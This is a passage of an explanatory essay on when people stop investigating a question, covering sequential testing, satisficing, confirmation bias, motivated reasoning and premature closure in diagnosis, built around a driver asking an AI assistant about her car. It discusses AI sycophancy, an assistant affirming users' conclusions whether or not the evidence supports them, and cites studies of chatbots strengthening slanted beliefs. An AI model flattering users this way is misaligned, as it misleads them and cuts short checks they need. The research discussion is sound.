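# How a Likeable AI Assistant Affects When People Stop Investigating a Question

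## How people decide that they have looked enough

A stopping rule is the condition under which a person stops investigating a question and accepts an answer. It may be explicit, like a scientist's plan to run forty trials, or just a sense of having done enough. Statisticians have worked on stopping rules since the 1940s, and psychologists, information scientists and medical researchers have since taken up the subject. People now work through questions with conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tell the assistant what they have concluded, and often read in reply that they are right. That agreement, and the friendliness that tends to come with it, may make people stop sooner than they otherwise would, but most of the relevant experiments have measured how sure people feel rather than when they stop.

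For example, a driver's year-old car battery has gone flat three times in a month, and the headlights dim when the engine idles. She suspects the alternator, which recharges the battery while the engine runs, but a faulty circuit that draws current overnight would also flatten the battery. After going through the symptoms with an assistant for twenty minutes, she types "so it's the alternator, right?" The assistant says yes and tells her she has done a good job of narrowing it down.

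The driver is now at the point of conclusion, meaning she has stated an answer but has not yet decided whether to check further. The "yes" is an affirmation, a reply that endorses what the user has said or concluded, whether or not it is right. The compliment shows warmth, which is a friendly and caring style of reply, whatever its content. An assistant can disagree warmly or affirm curtly. If the driver has come to like the assistant over those twenty minutes and to feel that it understands her, she has an affinity for it, which describes her feelings rather than any one reply.

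Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to affirm users when the evidence does not warrant it. Nobody could identify it from this exchange alone, since the alternator may well be at fault. A reader would need several conversations, including some in which the user is wrong, to tell a sycophantic assistant from one that agrees because the user has a good case.

A nearby garage would test the charging system for $20. Taking the car there would be verification, which means checking an answer against another source before accepting it. If the driver orders a new alternator instead, that may be premature closure, a term from research on diagnostic error for accepting an answer before considering evidence that was available and worth getting. Premature closure does not depend on whether the answer is right. The driver may have stopped too soon even if the alternator was the problem, and skipping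 a test that was not worth the money would not be premature closure even if she turned out to be wrong. Overreliance does depend on the outcome, because it means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Judging whether she closed the question prematurely requires some account of when she should have stopped.

### When a search ought to end

According to decision theory, a person should stop investigating when the expected value of another check falls below its cost. A check has value only if its result could change what the person does, now or after further checks. Suppose a new alternator costs $400 fitted, the driver wastes all of it if the fault lies elsewhere, and the garage's test would show for certain whether the alternator is faulty. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the alternator is sound, the test has a 50% chance of saving her $400, so it is worth $200 to her. Once she is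 90% sure that the alternator is faulty, the test is worth $40. At 96% it is worth $16, which is less than the garage charges, so she should stop and buy the part.

The same reasoning can be expressed as a threshold. The test costs $20 and a mistake costs $400, so the two balance when her chance of being wrong is 20/400, or 5%. She should therefore keep testing until she is 95% sure, or 19 to 1. The threshold rises with the cost of a mistake, so if a wrong repair would cost her $2,000 in parts and lost work, she should keep testing until she is 99% sure, or 99 to 1.

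Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, gave the threshold rule its classic form during the Second World War, while working on industrial quality control. Inspectors usually fixed a sample size in advance, tested every item in the sample and then judged the batch. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the inspector looks at the evidence after every item and stops as soon as it is strong enough in either direction. The inspector measures its strength with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. After each new independent observation, the inspector multiplies the running total by that observation's likelihood ratio. The inspector accepts the hypothesis if the total passes an upper limit, rejects it if the total drops below a lower one, and otherwise tests another item.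 Wald's test tracks only the likelihood ratio, but for a person who starts at even odds, the running total is also the odds in favour of the hypothesis.

The driver starts at odds of 1 to 1 that the alternator is the cause, and will accept that it is at 19 to 1. Her checks are easy but rather weak. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning the result she sees is three times as probable if the alternator is failing as it is if the alternator is fine.

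| Confirming checks so far | Odds for the alternator | Probability | What the garage's test is still worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | $200 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | $100 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | $40 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% | $14 |

Two confirming checks bring the odds to 9 to 1, short of the threshold. A third brings them to 27 to 1, and she stops. Her question to the assistant therefore came too early if she had made only two checks, because she still had reason to continue, but not if she had made three. With the $2,000 mistake she would need five checks, since four give only 81 to 1.

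Real checks give mixed results. Suppose each check points to the alternator three times in four when the alternator is at fault, and one time in four when it is not. A favourable result then multiplies her odds by 3 and an unfavourable one divides them by 3, so she stops when one kind of result leads the other by three. This takes between five and six checks on average, and she is wrong one time in 28. If she had fixed the number of checks beforehand and gone with the majority, she would have needed eleven to be as accurate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this kind of sequential test.

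The arithmetic assumes that the checks are independent, so that each adds new information. Dim headlights and a dim dashboard are nearly the same observation, and an assistant that has only the driver's own account may likewise add little to the product. The arithmetic also assumes that the driver knows the likelihood ratios. People tend to look for what should occur if their hypothesis is true, a habit called positive testing, but some of what they find would have occurred even if it were false.

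Researchers who study web search have arrived at much the same principle. *Searching and Stopping* (Maxwell, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2015) reviews the field and describes an economic model in which the searcher stops when the marginal gain equals the marginal cost. It also describes a model, borrowed from the study of foraging animals, in which the searcher leaves a list of results once it yields less per minute than the search has yielded on average. Both models describe what a searcher should do, and they predict what people actually do only to the extent that people can estimate how much they would gain by continuing.

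### What people do instead

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought that people set some standard of adequacy and take the first option that meets it, without trying to find the best. He coined the word "satisficing" for this. Interview studies of searchers support his view, at least in how people describe their own behavior. According to Maxwell and colleagues, many such studies concluded that people stop on an intuition that what they have found is "good enough". In one of them, senior arts administrators often stopped because they were satisfied, even though they believed that more information was available.

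Satisficing need not be a mistake. If the driver raises her standard for what is adequate when an error would be more serious, she will behave much as she would if she followed the threshold rule. But the feeling that something is adequate can also shift for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and the person may not be able to tell when this has happened.

Some researchers have tried to break the feeling down into distinct cognitive stopping rules. Kathryn Nickles and colleagues proposed four in 1995, and Glenn Browne, Mitzi Pitts and James Wetherbe later added a fifth. The battery problem can illustrate them all:

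- Mental list: the driver decides beforehand that she wants to know the battery's age, the state of the drive belt and the charging voltage, and she stops when she has all three.
- Single criterion: she cares only about the charging voltage and stops when she has it.
- Magnitude threshold: she reads until she has enough, say five forum threads, whatever they contain.
- Difference threshold: she stops when the sixth thread repeats what the first five said.
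- Representational stability: she stops when her overall picture of what is wrong with the car no longer changes as she reads.

Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe tested the rules in 2007 on 115 students, each of whom did three tasks on the web with no time limit. Two tasks were of a familiar kind, choosing a television from one shop's site and finding a job with one large company. For the third, which was deliberately obscure, the students had to find a map of the Battle of Fallen Timbers and draw the battlefield from memory. Afterwards they wrote down why they had stopped and how they had decided to, and coders matched each answer to a rule. Gerhart and Windsor repeated the experiment in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality* (2017) with 124 students, who worked online and described the battlefield in words instead of drawing it.

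| Rule (% of participants, 2007 → 2017) | Television | Job | Battle map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental list | 55 → 54 | 55 → 50 | 12 → 6 |
| Single criterion | 16 → 24 | 12 → 17 | 3 → 6 |
| Magnitude threshold | 13 → 9 | 7 → 17 | 49 → 57 |
| Representational stability | 9 → 7 | 3 → 6 | 20 → 19 |
| Difference threshold | 0 → 6 | 1 → 2 | 7 → 11 |
| None of these | 8 → 0 | 23 → 8 | 10 → 2 |

The main pattern held up well over a decade in which the web changed a great deal. Most people worked from a list when they knew what they were looking for, and stopped at an amount that felt like enough when they didn't. The details are less certain. The three coders in the replication agreed only moderately at first (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and fewer than half of the 271 students who began gave usable answers. The paper's discussion also says that more answers fell outside the five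 rules than in 2007, but by its own counts the number fell from 46 to 12. All of these findings rely on people's explanations of their own behaviour after the fact, which may not identify the actual cause.

The driver's problem is more like the battle map task than the television task, because she is not a mechanic and could not have said beforehand which facts would settle it. For tasks of that sort, roughly seven in ten participants in both years said they had stopped either because they had enough information or because their picture of the matter had stopped changing. Both reasons are judgments about one's own state of mind, so a reassuring reply could plausibly lead someone to either one without adding any facts about the car. It is harder to see how reassurance alone could let someone check off "charging voltage" on a list of facts to find. Neither experiment tested this, because participants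 had no assistant to consult.

Observed behaviour gives a less clear picture than self-report. Maxwell and colleagues took the search logs of 48 undergraduates, who had twenty minutes per topic to collect relevant documents, and compared where they abandoned a page of results with six candidate strategies. The best match was a frustration rule, under which the searcher leaves after seeing nine or ten irrelevant results. A fixed rule of stopping at the thirteenth result did almost as well. The study did not test satisfaction rules, under which people stop when they have found enough, because the task was to find as much as possible in the time, so there was no point at which a searcher could be satisfied. Maxwell later varied the task and the goal in *Modelling Search and Stopping in Interactive Information Retrieval* (2019) and found that no single strategy stood out. Searchers adapted to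 their circumstances, and strategies that combined satisfaction with frustration approximated their behaviour consistently well.

People can also end a session without having finished investigating. *Stopped yet Completed* (2024), a diary study of 25 people with real tasks that stretched over several sessions, identified six main reasons for ending a session. When the driver closes the chat window, she may well come back to the question the next day, so she has not necessarily accepted the alternator as the answer. Ordering the part would be better evidence that she has.

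People also seem to be poor judges of how soon they will make up their minds. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, Klein and O'Brien (2018) found that people overlook how quickly they reach conclusions, so they gather and share more information than anyone will use. FORRT, an open-science group that catalogs replications, lists one 2024 replication of the study as successful. If the finding holds for inquiries like the driver's, she may make up her mind well before she types her question, and a good part of her reading by then may have served no purpose.

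### Confidence and the wish for more information

The feeling of having enough is hard to study directly, but psychologists routinely measure something closely related to it: confidence, a person's own estimate of the chance that a judgment is right. It makes sense for people to rely on confidence when deciding whether to keep searching. Under the threshold rule, a person stops when the odds reach a set level, and felt confidence is the closest thing to those odds that most people have.

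Confident people are usually also more accurate, so they may ask for less information only because the question was easy. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (Desender, Boldt and Yeung, 2018) tested whether confidence itself affects information seeking by comparing weak visual evidence with strong but variable visual evidence. The experimenters adjusted the two until participants did equally well on both, but people still felt less sure when the evidence was variable. When they could see more evidence before answering, they chose to do so more often in the variable condition, although they were no less accurate in it. The first experiment had 20 participants, and a preregistered replication with 50 gave the same result.

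In a follow-up study, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) flashed eight coloured shapes for a fifth of a second and asked people whether the average colour was nearer red or blue. People gained 5 points for a correct final answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, and lost 1 if they chose to see an easier version of the display before answering. Since a correct answer was worth 10 points more than a wrong one, another look was worth taking whenever it raised the chance of being correct by more than ten percentage points. People asked to see the display again more often when they were less confident, even after allowing for accuracy, speed and the difficulty of the display. However, the analysis covered only 15 people, and unlike in the 2018 study, the two kinds of evidence did not produce different levels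 of confidence, so the result is a correlation and weaker than the earlier one.

Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024), in *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, tested how confidence affects whether people seek more information about news. They showed 258 students short items on ecology, democracy and social justice, chosen because readers could not tell the true ones from the false. The students were right 51.6% of the time, about chance, and their confidence explained only about 0.1% of the variation in whether they were right. They still relied on it when deciding whether to ask for a fact-checking article. When they judged an item false, the odds that they would ask for one were about six times higher at the lowest confidence than at the highest. For items they judged true, the odds were 2.6 times higher. These requests should be called verification only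 with caution, because the articles arrived by email after the experiment, too late to change an answer. But they clearly show that the students let confidence almost unrelated to accuracy guide what they wanted to know.

The link also appears outside the laboratory. *Thinking without knowing* (2023), a study of overconfident blackjack players, cites consumer research in which people who felt knowledgeable about mortgages were less likely to use an educational website on home buying, and spent less time on it when they did. Such studies compare different people, and those who feel knowledgeable may actually know more. The strength of the link also varies from person to person. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* (2020) let participants pay to see more evidence after a first guess, and a later review, *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), concludes that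 confidence has less influence on information search in people inclined to dogmatism.

### Why a rise in confidence is not yet an earlier stop

An assistant's agreement can raise a person's confidence without shortening her search. Suppose it lifts the driver's felt odds from 9 to 1 to 15 to 1. She is more confident, but she is still short of the 19 to 1 at which she stops, so she makes her third check anyway. If it lifts them from 27 to 1 to 50 to 1, she had already stopped. Agreement ends the search sooner only when it moves her past the threshold while she still has a check to make, and an average increase on a rating scale does not show how many people this happened to.

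In a series of experiments on choice under uncertainty, Wei (2021), in *Confidence and Information Seeking in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, found that people became more confident at the moment of deciding, beyond any change in their chance of being right. She attributes this to the act of commitment itself. The increase had no lasting effect on how much information they then sought. Its timing may be part of the reason. In May 2026, De Laere, van Holst and Mamassian, in *Confidence Updating of Visual Information Gathering in Difficult and Costly Situations*, described it as unclear whether people monitor their confidence continuously while they gather information. If people check it only now and then, a brief rise could pass without affecting their search.

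In a free-stopping study, participants decide when to stop investigating, while in a fixed-length study the researchers set the number of rounds or the amount of material, and everyone goes through all of it. A fixed-length study can measure how sure people became, but it cannot show when they would have stopped. Such designs are convenient because every participant sees the same evidence, and they are common. *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments* notes that earlier work on confidence has often given participants no control over what they sample.

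*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) asked 1,261 people to advise a school that was running out of water on whether to merge with another. Some read arguments on both sides, and the rest read only the arguments for one. Those with half the material considered themselves just as well informed, and they were more confident in their advice (71 on a scale of 100, against 65). Because the design fixed how much everyone read, the study can't show whether the more confident group would have stopped reading sooner. The researchers did ask some participants how curious they would be to read a second article, and the answers were practically unrelated to confidence, with a correlation of 0.02. This is weak evidence about what people would do, since saying that one is curious takes no effort, but it is a reason not to treat confidence as a measure of curiosity,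 or the reverse.

Direct evidence on how inflated confidence affects people's search for information is still scarce, as *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* (2024) noted. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, come closest, because they tested the same 86 students both with a fixed amount of information and with the freedom to stop early. The students diagnosed hypothetical patients whose symptoms appeared in three stages. One group worked without a sheet of diseases and symptoms, another studied the sheet for five minutes beforehand, and another kept it throughout. When everyone had to see all three stages, confidence at the last stage exceeded accuracy by 37 percentage points in the five-minute group, compared with 23 in the group without the sheet and 3 in the group that kept it. When students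 could stop early, the five-minute group asked for more symptoms after the first stage in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups.

So the group with the most excess confidence stopped soonest, as the shortcut predicts. But Hong and colleagues varied what the students knew, not how confident they were, so five minutes of cramming may have led students to ask for fewer symptoms for some other reason. It is also unclear whether stopping early did any harm. In the free-stopping half, the three groups were about equally accurate, and in the fixed-length half, the later symptoms did not reliably improve anyone's diagnoses. Hong and colleagues write about premature closure, but under the definition used here, stopping was premature only if the symptoms the students skipped were worth asking for.

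## How an expected or welcome answer shortens the search

People tend to settle early on answers that they expect or would like to be true, a tendency psychologists documented decades before AI assistants were available. The driver expects the alternator to be at fault. She may also hope that it is, because a mechanic could take days to trace a faulty circuit. Her expectation or hope could end her search early in three ways. She might choose checks that would come out the same whether or not she is right. She might treat a vague result as stronger support than it is. Or she might choose and interpret her checks well, but accept that the alternator is at fault at odds of 9 to 1 when she would have required 19 to 1 for an answer she disliked.

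Only the lower threshold changes when a driver intends to stop. A driver who picks poor checks or misreads them still intends to stop at odds of 19 to 1, but she overestimates the odds and stops too early, so she needs better checks. A driver with a low threshold already has a fair idea of the odds and needs a reason to make one more check.

### Choosing tests that are bound to agree

The best-known demonstration is a number puzzle from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 conformed to a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and the experimenter said whether it fitted the rule. The students kept a written record, so they didn't have to memorise anything, and they could test as many sets as they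 liked within 45 minutes. They were to announce a rule only when they felt "highly confident" that they had found it. If the rule was wrong, the experimenter said so and the student carried on.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but most students first thought of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fitted, and she announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. When she heard this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She proposed two more versions of much the same idea before she tried 1-4-9, which has no regular spacing, and found the rule after 17 minutes.

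The 29 students chose when to stop testing and announce a rule. Twenty-two (76%) announced a wrong rule first, six were right the first time, and one never announced a rule. Students whose first rule was wrong had run an average of 3.7 tests before announcing it, compared with 8 for those who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. Eighteen of the 22 announced a rule that included the reason for their first test, so most had the idea before they had tested anything.

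The set 8-10-12 is certain to fit whether the rule is "goes up by two" or "goes up", so the likelihood ratio between the two rules is 1. Four such tests leave the odds between them unchanged. Testing a set such as 2-4-7 would have eliminated "goes up by two" in one test.

All of this could happen without a low threshold. The 19-year-old, for example, may have wanted strong evidence and believed that she had it. The instructions also asked students to find the rule with as few sets as possible, which favours short searches whatever the students expected. And students may have announced a rule to ask the experimenter whether it was right, much as the driver ended her message with "right?" Wason thought this unlikely for the nine students who announced two or more wrong rules. Those who announced only one wrong rule were surprised, which suggests that they, at least, had made up their minds.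 Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave the puzzle to people working with an AI assistant, but their study was fixed at three rounds.

### When positive testing is the better choice

For a long time psychologists read Wason's result as proof that people try to confirm their beliefs when they ought to be trying to refute them. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this runs two things together. A person can test a case in which she expects a "no", or she can test the case most likely to prove her wrong. In Wason's puzzle these happen to coincide. In general they don't, because the useful test depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Their examples all start from the hypothesis "goes up by two":

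| True rule | The hypothesis is | Can a set that goes up by two expose the error? | Can a set that does not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | too narrow | No | Yes, 2-4-7 fits |
| Three even numbers | partly right | Yes, 1-3-5 fails | Yes, 4-6-2 fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | Yes, 1-3-5 fails | No |

If the rule were "consecutive even numbers", someone who tested only sets that do not go up by two would be misled as badly as Wason's students were when the rule was "increasing numbers". A person in the middle of an inquiry usually cannot tell which of these situations she is in.

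Klayman and Ha then asked which kind of test is more likely to turn up an error when the tester does not know. Let *t* be the share of all cases that really have the property of interest, and *h* the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let *z⁺* be the chance that a case the hypothesis picks out turns out not to have the property, and *z⁻* the chance that a case it leaves out turns out to have it. Then

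*z⁺* = 1 − *t*/*h* + *z⁻* × (1 − *h*)/*h*.

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that *h* equals *t*, this reduces to *z⁺* = *z⁻* × (1 − *t*)/*t*. When fewer than half of all cases have the property, *z⁺* is larger than *z⁻*, so a positive test is more likely than a negative test to expose a mistake.

Suppose that 50 cars in every 1,000 have a failing alternator, and a mechanic believes that these cars, and no others, have dim headlights at idle. In fact, 50 cars have dim headlights, and only 30 of those have a failing alternator. Examining a car with dim headlights gives him a 20 in 50 chance (40%) of finding an exception to his theory, compared with 20 in 950 (about 2%) for a car with normal headlights. He would therefore usually discover his mistake much sooner by examining the cars he expects to have a failing alternator. Klayman and Ha thought that most things people investigate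 are similarly uncommon, and gave schizophrenia and stars with planets as examples.

Wason's puzzle violates the assumption about size. Increasing sets are a minority, about one in six of all sets of three numbers, but sets that go up by exactly two are far rarer. Every set that fits the hypothesis also fits the true rule, so *z⁺* is zero and no number of positive tests will reveal the error. The driver could be in the same position. A slipping drive belt also stops the alternator from charging the battery and dims the headlights. If the truth is "something is wrong with the charging" and her hypothesis is "the alternator has failed", most of the signs she looks for will be there.

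People can escape the trap without becoming more sceptical. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, who kept Wason's rule but labelled each set DAX or MED instead of answering yes or no. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated MED as a second rule to discover and ran positive tests of it too, and many more of them solved the puzzle. The driver could likewise treat the faulty circuit as a separate theory and ask what she should see if it were true.

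### Narrow search terms

Wason's students had to invent every test themselves. A search engine returns a page of results for each query, but the query can still be a positive test. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her may type "caffeine health risks" instead of the neutral "caffeine health effects", and the search engine will return pages about risks. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined this in 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, with a total of 9,906 participants. They found that people's prior beliefs influence their search terms and that search algorithms interpret those terms narrowly, which together limit how far people revise their beliefs. According to Tulane University, where Leung works, the same happened with AI tools such as ChatGPT. The answers often mentioned opposing views briefly,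 but users still came away with stronger beliefs that matched the slant of their question.

Leung and Urminsky also tested ways to correct the problem. Prompting people to consider other perspectives or to run more searches did little. Pointing out the bias in their search terms had only a small effect on their final opinions, Scientific American reported. People revised their beliefs more when they used search engine and chatbot interfaces that Leung and Urminsky had built to return broader material, however narrow the query was. Participants rated the broader results as just as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones, which suggests that they had not been avoiding opposing views on purpose. This makes broader results a plausible remedy for designers to adopt.

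The weak effect of asking for more searches shows that searching longer is not the same as searching better. If all her queries lean the same way, a person can search twice as long and learn little about whether she is wrong. These studies reported effects on beliefs, so they do not show whether one-sided results also led people to stop sooner.

Searching to confirm a false belief can still weaken it. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* (2021) asked some participants to confirm what they were already inclined to believe about a piece of misinformation. Searching online reduced false belief on average whatever the goal, and most among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had set out to confirm it. Perhaps corrections of a well-known falsehood are so common online that even a slanted query brings them up, whereas a topic like the health effects of caffeine has plenty of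 respectable material on each side.

The searcher's skill also seems to matter. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* (2021) comes closer to studying when people stop, because it recorded how long they spent on the results pages. Among participants with a negative bias, those with low health literacy browsed the results for less time than a neutral group and opened fewer pages that contradicted their view. Those with high health literacy browsed for longer and opened more such pages. Participants with a positive bias did not differ from the neutral group in browsing time, so bias did not always shorten the search.

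### Reading the evidence favourably

Two people can make the same check and give the result different weight. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, thought of more objections to them and judged them weaker. They accepted arguments that agreed with their beliefs more readily. Scrutinising an argument is a small search for flaws, and people seem to end that search sooner when they like the conclusion. So they may judge an argument favourably because they stopped looking for flaws early.

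The bias can occur without strong feelings. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020), participants made simple visual judgments with hardly any emotional content and then saw further evidence. When they had been highly confident in their first decision, their brains processed evidence that agreed with it more strongly than evidence against it. Confidence can therefore do harm even when it does not end a search. If an early "yes" makes the driver surer that the alternator is at fault and she then reads three more forum threads, she may give too little weight to any thread that points to a faulty circuit, and so gain little from the extra reading.

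### Accepting a welcome answer on less evidence

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested when people decide they have enough evidence. Participants were told they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each put saliva on a strip of paper and watched for it to turn green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so participants had to decide for themselves when the test was complete. The psychologist Dan Gilbert, whose summary appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, says that people hoping for green waited a lot longer. They were also more likely to repeat the test, and they rated it as less accurate.

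In another of the experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards of damning information one at a time, stopping once they had reached a firm conclusion. Gilbert reports that people who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked him kept turning them over. In these free-stopping studies, an unwelcome answer clearly prolonged the search.

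It is less clear that anyone's threshold changed. A person who already has good reason to expect an answer needs less new evidence to accept it, and *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) discusses the possibility that welcome conclusions simply seem more plausible given what people already believe. Suppose the driver learns from reliable repair records that the alternator is to blame in nine out of ten cases like hers. She starts at 9 to 1, and one confirming check with a likelihood ratio of 3 takes her to 27 to 1. She stops after one check instead of the three she would otherwise have needed, but her threshold is still 19 to 1 and she is no more likely to be wrong.

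The same explanation could apply to the saliva test. If one person in 20 has the deficiency, a participant who knows this starts at 19 to 1 in favour of being healthy and could accept good news without a test. To accept bad news at the same 19 to 1, she would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 361, or six checks like the driver's. An unbiased person would therefore wait longer when the strip seemed to indicate bad news. Likewise, someone who believes that pleasant people are generally brighter would want more cards before deciding that a likeable student was dim.

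Still, a reasonable person would consider the harm a mistake could do as well as rarity. Someone who wrongly accepts that she has a dangerous deficiency will probably learn of the mistake when she sees a doctor, but if she wrongly accepts that she is healthy, she may go untreated. Since the threshold should rise with the harm a mistake could do, this is a reason to demand more evidence for good news. The experiments with the strip do not show how the two considerations balance, so they cannot settle whether the participants were unreasonable.

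Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, point out that medical examples often confuse what is unwelcome with what is unlikely, and they designed a game to separate the two. In each of 80 rounds, participants watched televisions and telephones move along a conveyor belt on a screen. They judged whether the belt belonged to a television factory, where each item had a 60% chance of being a television, or a telephone factory, where the proportions were reversed. They could answer at any point, and the stream continued until they did. They gained points for a correct answer and lost points for a wrong one.

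The experimenters also randomly assigned each participant an "investment" in one kind of factory. She received a bonus on every round in that kind of factory and a penalty on every round in the other, whatever she answered. She therefore had a reason to hope for one factory but no financial reason to say she was in it. The two kinds were equally likely on every round. Before starting, participants played 20 practice rounds that showed them which factory they were in, and answered questions to check they understood the rules.

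The 84 participants in the analysis saw fewer items before judging they were in the welcome factory than before judging they were in the unwelcome one. They chose the welcome factory on 53.7% of rounds, more often than they were in it. They mistook 31% of unwelcome factories for welcome ones, and 25% of welcome factories for unwelcome ones. A second experiment with 92 people showed the same pattern.

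Of the experiments described here, the factory experiment most convincingly rules out the objection that strong priors justified stopping early. Neither factory was more common, and chance decided which one each participant would hope for. Wason's puzzle does not rule out the objection, because a student could reasonably assume that someone who gives 2-4-6 as an example is thinking of a rule about even spacing. A strong prior would not make the students' tests more informative, but it could justify running so few.

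Gesiarz and colleagues then asked whether people had needed less evidence for the welcome answer or had read the evidence favourably. They fitted a drift-diffusion model, which, like Wald's test, adds up evidence until the total reaches one of two limits. The model includes where the total starts and how fast evidence moves it, called the drift rate. If people start nearer the limit for the welcome answer with no reason to, they need less evidence to reach it, which amounts to a lower threshold for that answer. If welcome evidence moves the total faster, they are giving that evidence too much weight.

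The best-fitting model included biases in both the starting point and the drift rate. The shift in the starting point was real but very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, participants started at 0.512 on average, about 2% of the way from neutral to the welcome limit. The bias in drift rate was more common, appearing in 87% of participants, compared with 62% for the starting point. It is also harder to correct. More evidence will eventually outweigh a small shift in the starting point, but if the person reads each new item with a bias, the error can grow as they continue.

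The game gave participants only a weak reason to want a particular answer, since 100 points were worth one cent. People who badly want an answer to be true may show larger effects. It is also unclear how much stopping early hurt participants' judgments. Their welcome verdicts were not reliably less accurate than their unwelcome ones, and the harm appeared mainly in their failure to recognise some unwelcome factories.

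### Wanting any answer at all

A person can also want an answer quickly without minding which one it is. Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster, in *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), called this the need for cognitive closure, a desire for a firm answer and an aversion to ambiguity. This need would lower the driver's threshold for accepting either the alternator or the faulty circuit as the explanation, whereas hoping for the alternator would lower it only for the alternator.

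Kruglanski and Webster described two tendencies that follow from this need. "Seizing" is taking hold of the first information that offers an answer, and "freezing" is holding on to that answer and resisting whatever might reopen the question. Seizing changes to freezing when a belief forms, which for the driver would be when they reach a conclusion or shortly before.

Researchers measure the need for closure with a questionnaire that Webster and Kruglanski published in 1994. People rate their agreement with 42 statements on a six-point scale. The statements cover decisiveness, closed-mindedness, discomfort with ambiguity, and preferences for order and predictability. Critics objected that the decisiveness items measured whether people can decide quickly rather than whether they want to. Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel replaced those items in 2007 and later produced a 15-item version. Experimenters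 can temporarily raise the need for closure with time pressure, noise or a dull task, or lower it by telling people they will have to justify their judgments.

Ofra Mayseless and Kruglanski used a free-stopping design in 1987, letting participants flash barely visible digits on a screen as often as they liked while trying to identify them. The experimenters told one group that forming clear-cut opinions was a sign of intelligence, and promised another group extra credit for accuracy. The group encouraged to be clear-cut looked the fewest times, the accuracy group looked the most, and a group with neither instruction fell in between. Strong prior expectations cannot explain this, because no group had more reason than another to expect a particular digit. But the promise of credit gave participants more to lose from a mistake, which is a good reason to look more often. Praise for clear-cut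 opinions could similarly have made a quick answer more rewarding. The experiment shows that motives affect when people stop, but it does not show that anyone stopped too soon.

In 1993, Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem found evidence of both seizing and freezing. They had people act as jurors and discuss a legal case with a partner who disagreed, with a noisy computer printer running nearby in some sessions. The noise made jurors harder to persuade if they had received enough information to form an opinion beforehand, and easier to persuade if they had not.

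## Premature closure in medical diagnosis

The term "premature closure" comes from medicine, and few other fields are as well suited to studying it. A doctor has to decide when to stop asking questions and ordering tests. Her notes record much of what she did before deciding, and a later scan, operation or autopsy may reveal the right answer. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) put the rate of diagnostic error at about 5% and write that malpractice claims suggest these errors are the most common, costly and dangerous medical mistakes.

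### What reviews of past errors can tell

Researchers long inferred premature closure from cases that had already gone wrong. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 diagnostic errors by specialists in internal medicine. The cases came from voluntary reports, hospital quality checks and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records and, when possible, interviewed the doctors. They found no fault in seven cases and counted 548 contributing factors in the other 93, about six per case. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and organisational problems such as poor communication to 65%. The most common single cause was premature closure, which they defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Lack of knowledge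 was an uncommon cause.

The reviewers knew that each diagnosis was wrong, which exposes this kind of study to hindsight bias. If the driver replaces her alternator and the battery goes flat again, anyone who then reads her conversation with the assistant will notice that she never checked for a faulty circuit. If the new alternator had fixed the car, the same conversation would look like efficient troubleshooting.

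The sample also contained only errors. If doctors had stopped considering alternatives early in 60 of the 100 cases, and also did so in 60 of every 100 cases they got right, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and early stopping would be no evidence of why the errors happened. Premature closure is also loosely defined. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) lists anchoring on early information as a separate bias, but includes "anchoring to early perceptions" in its description of premature closure.

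### Timing how students read a case

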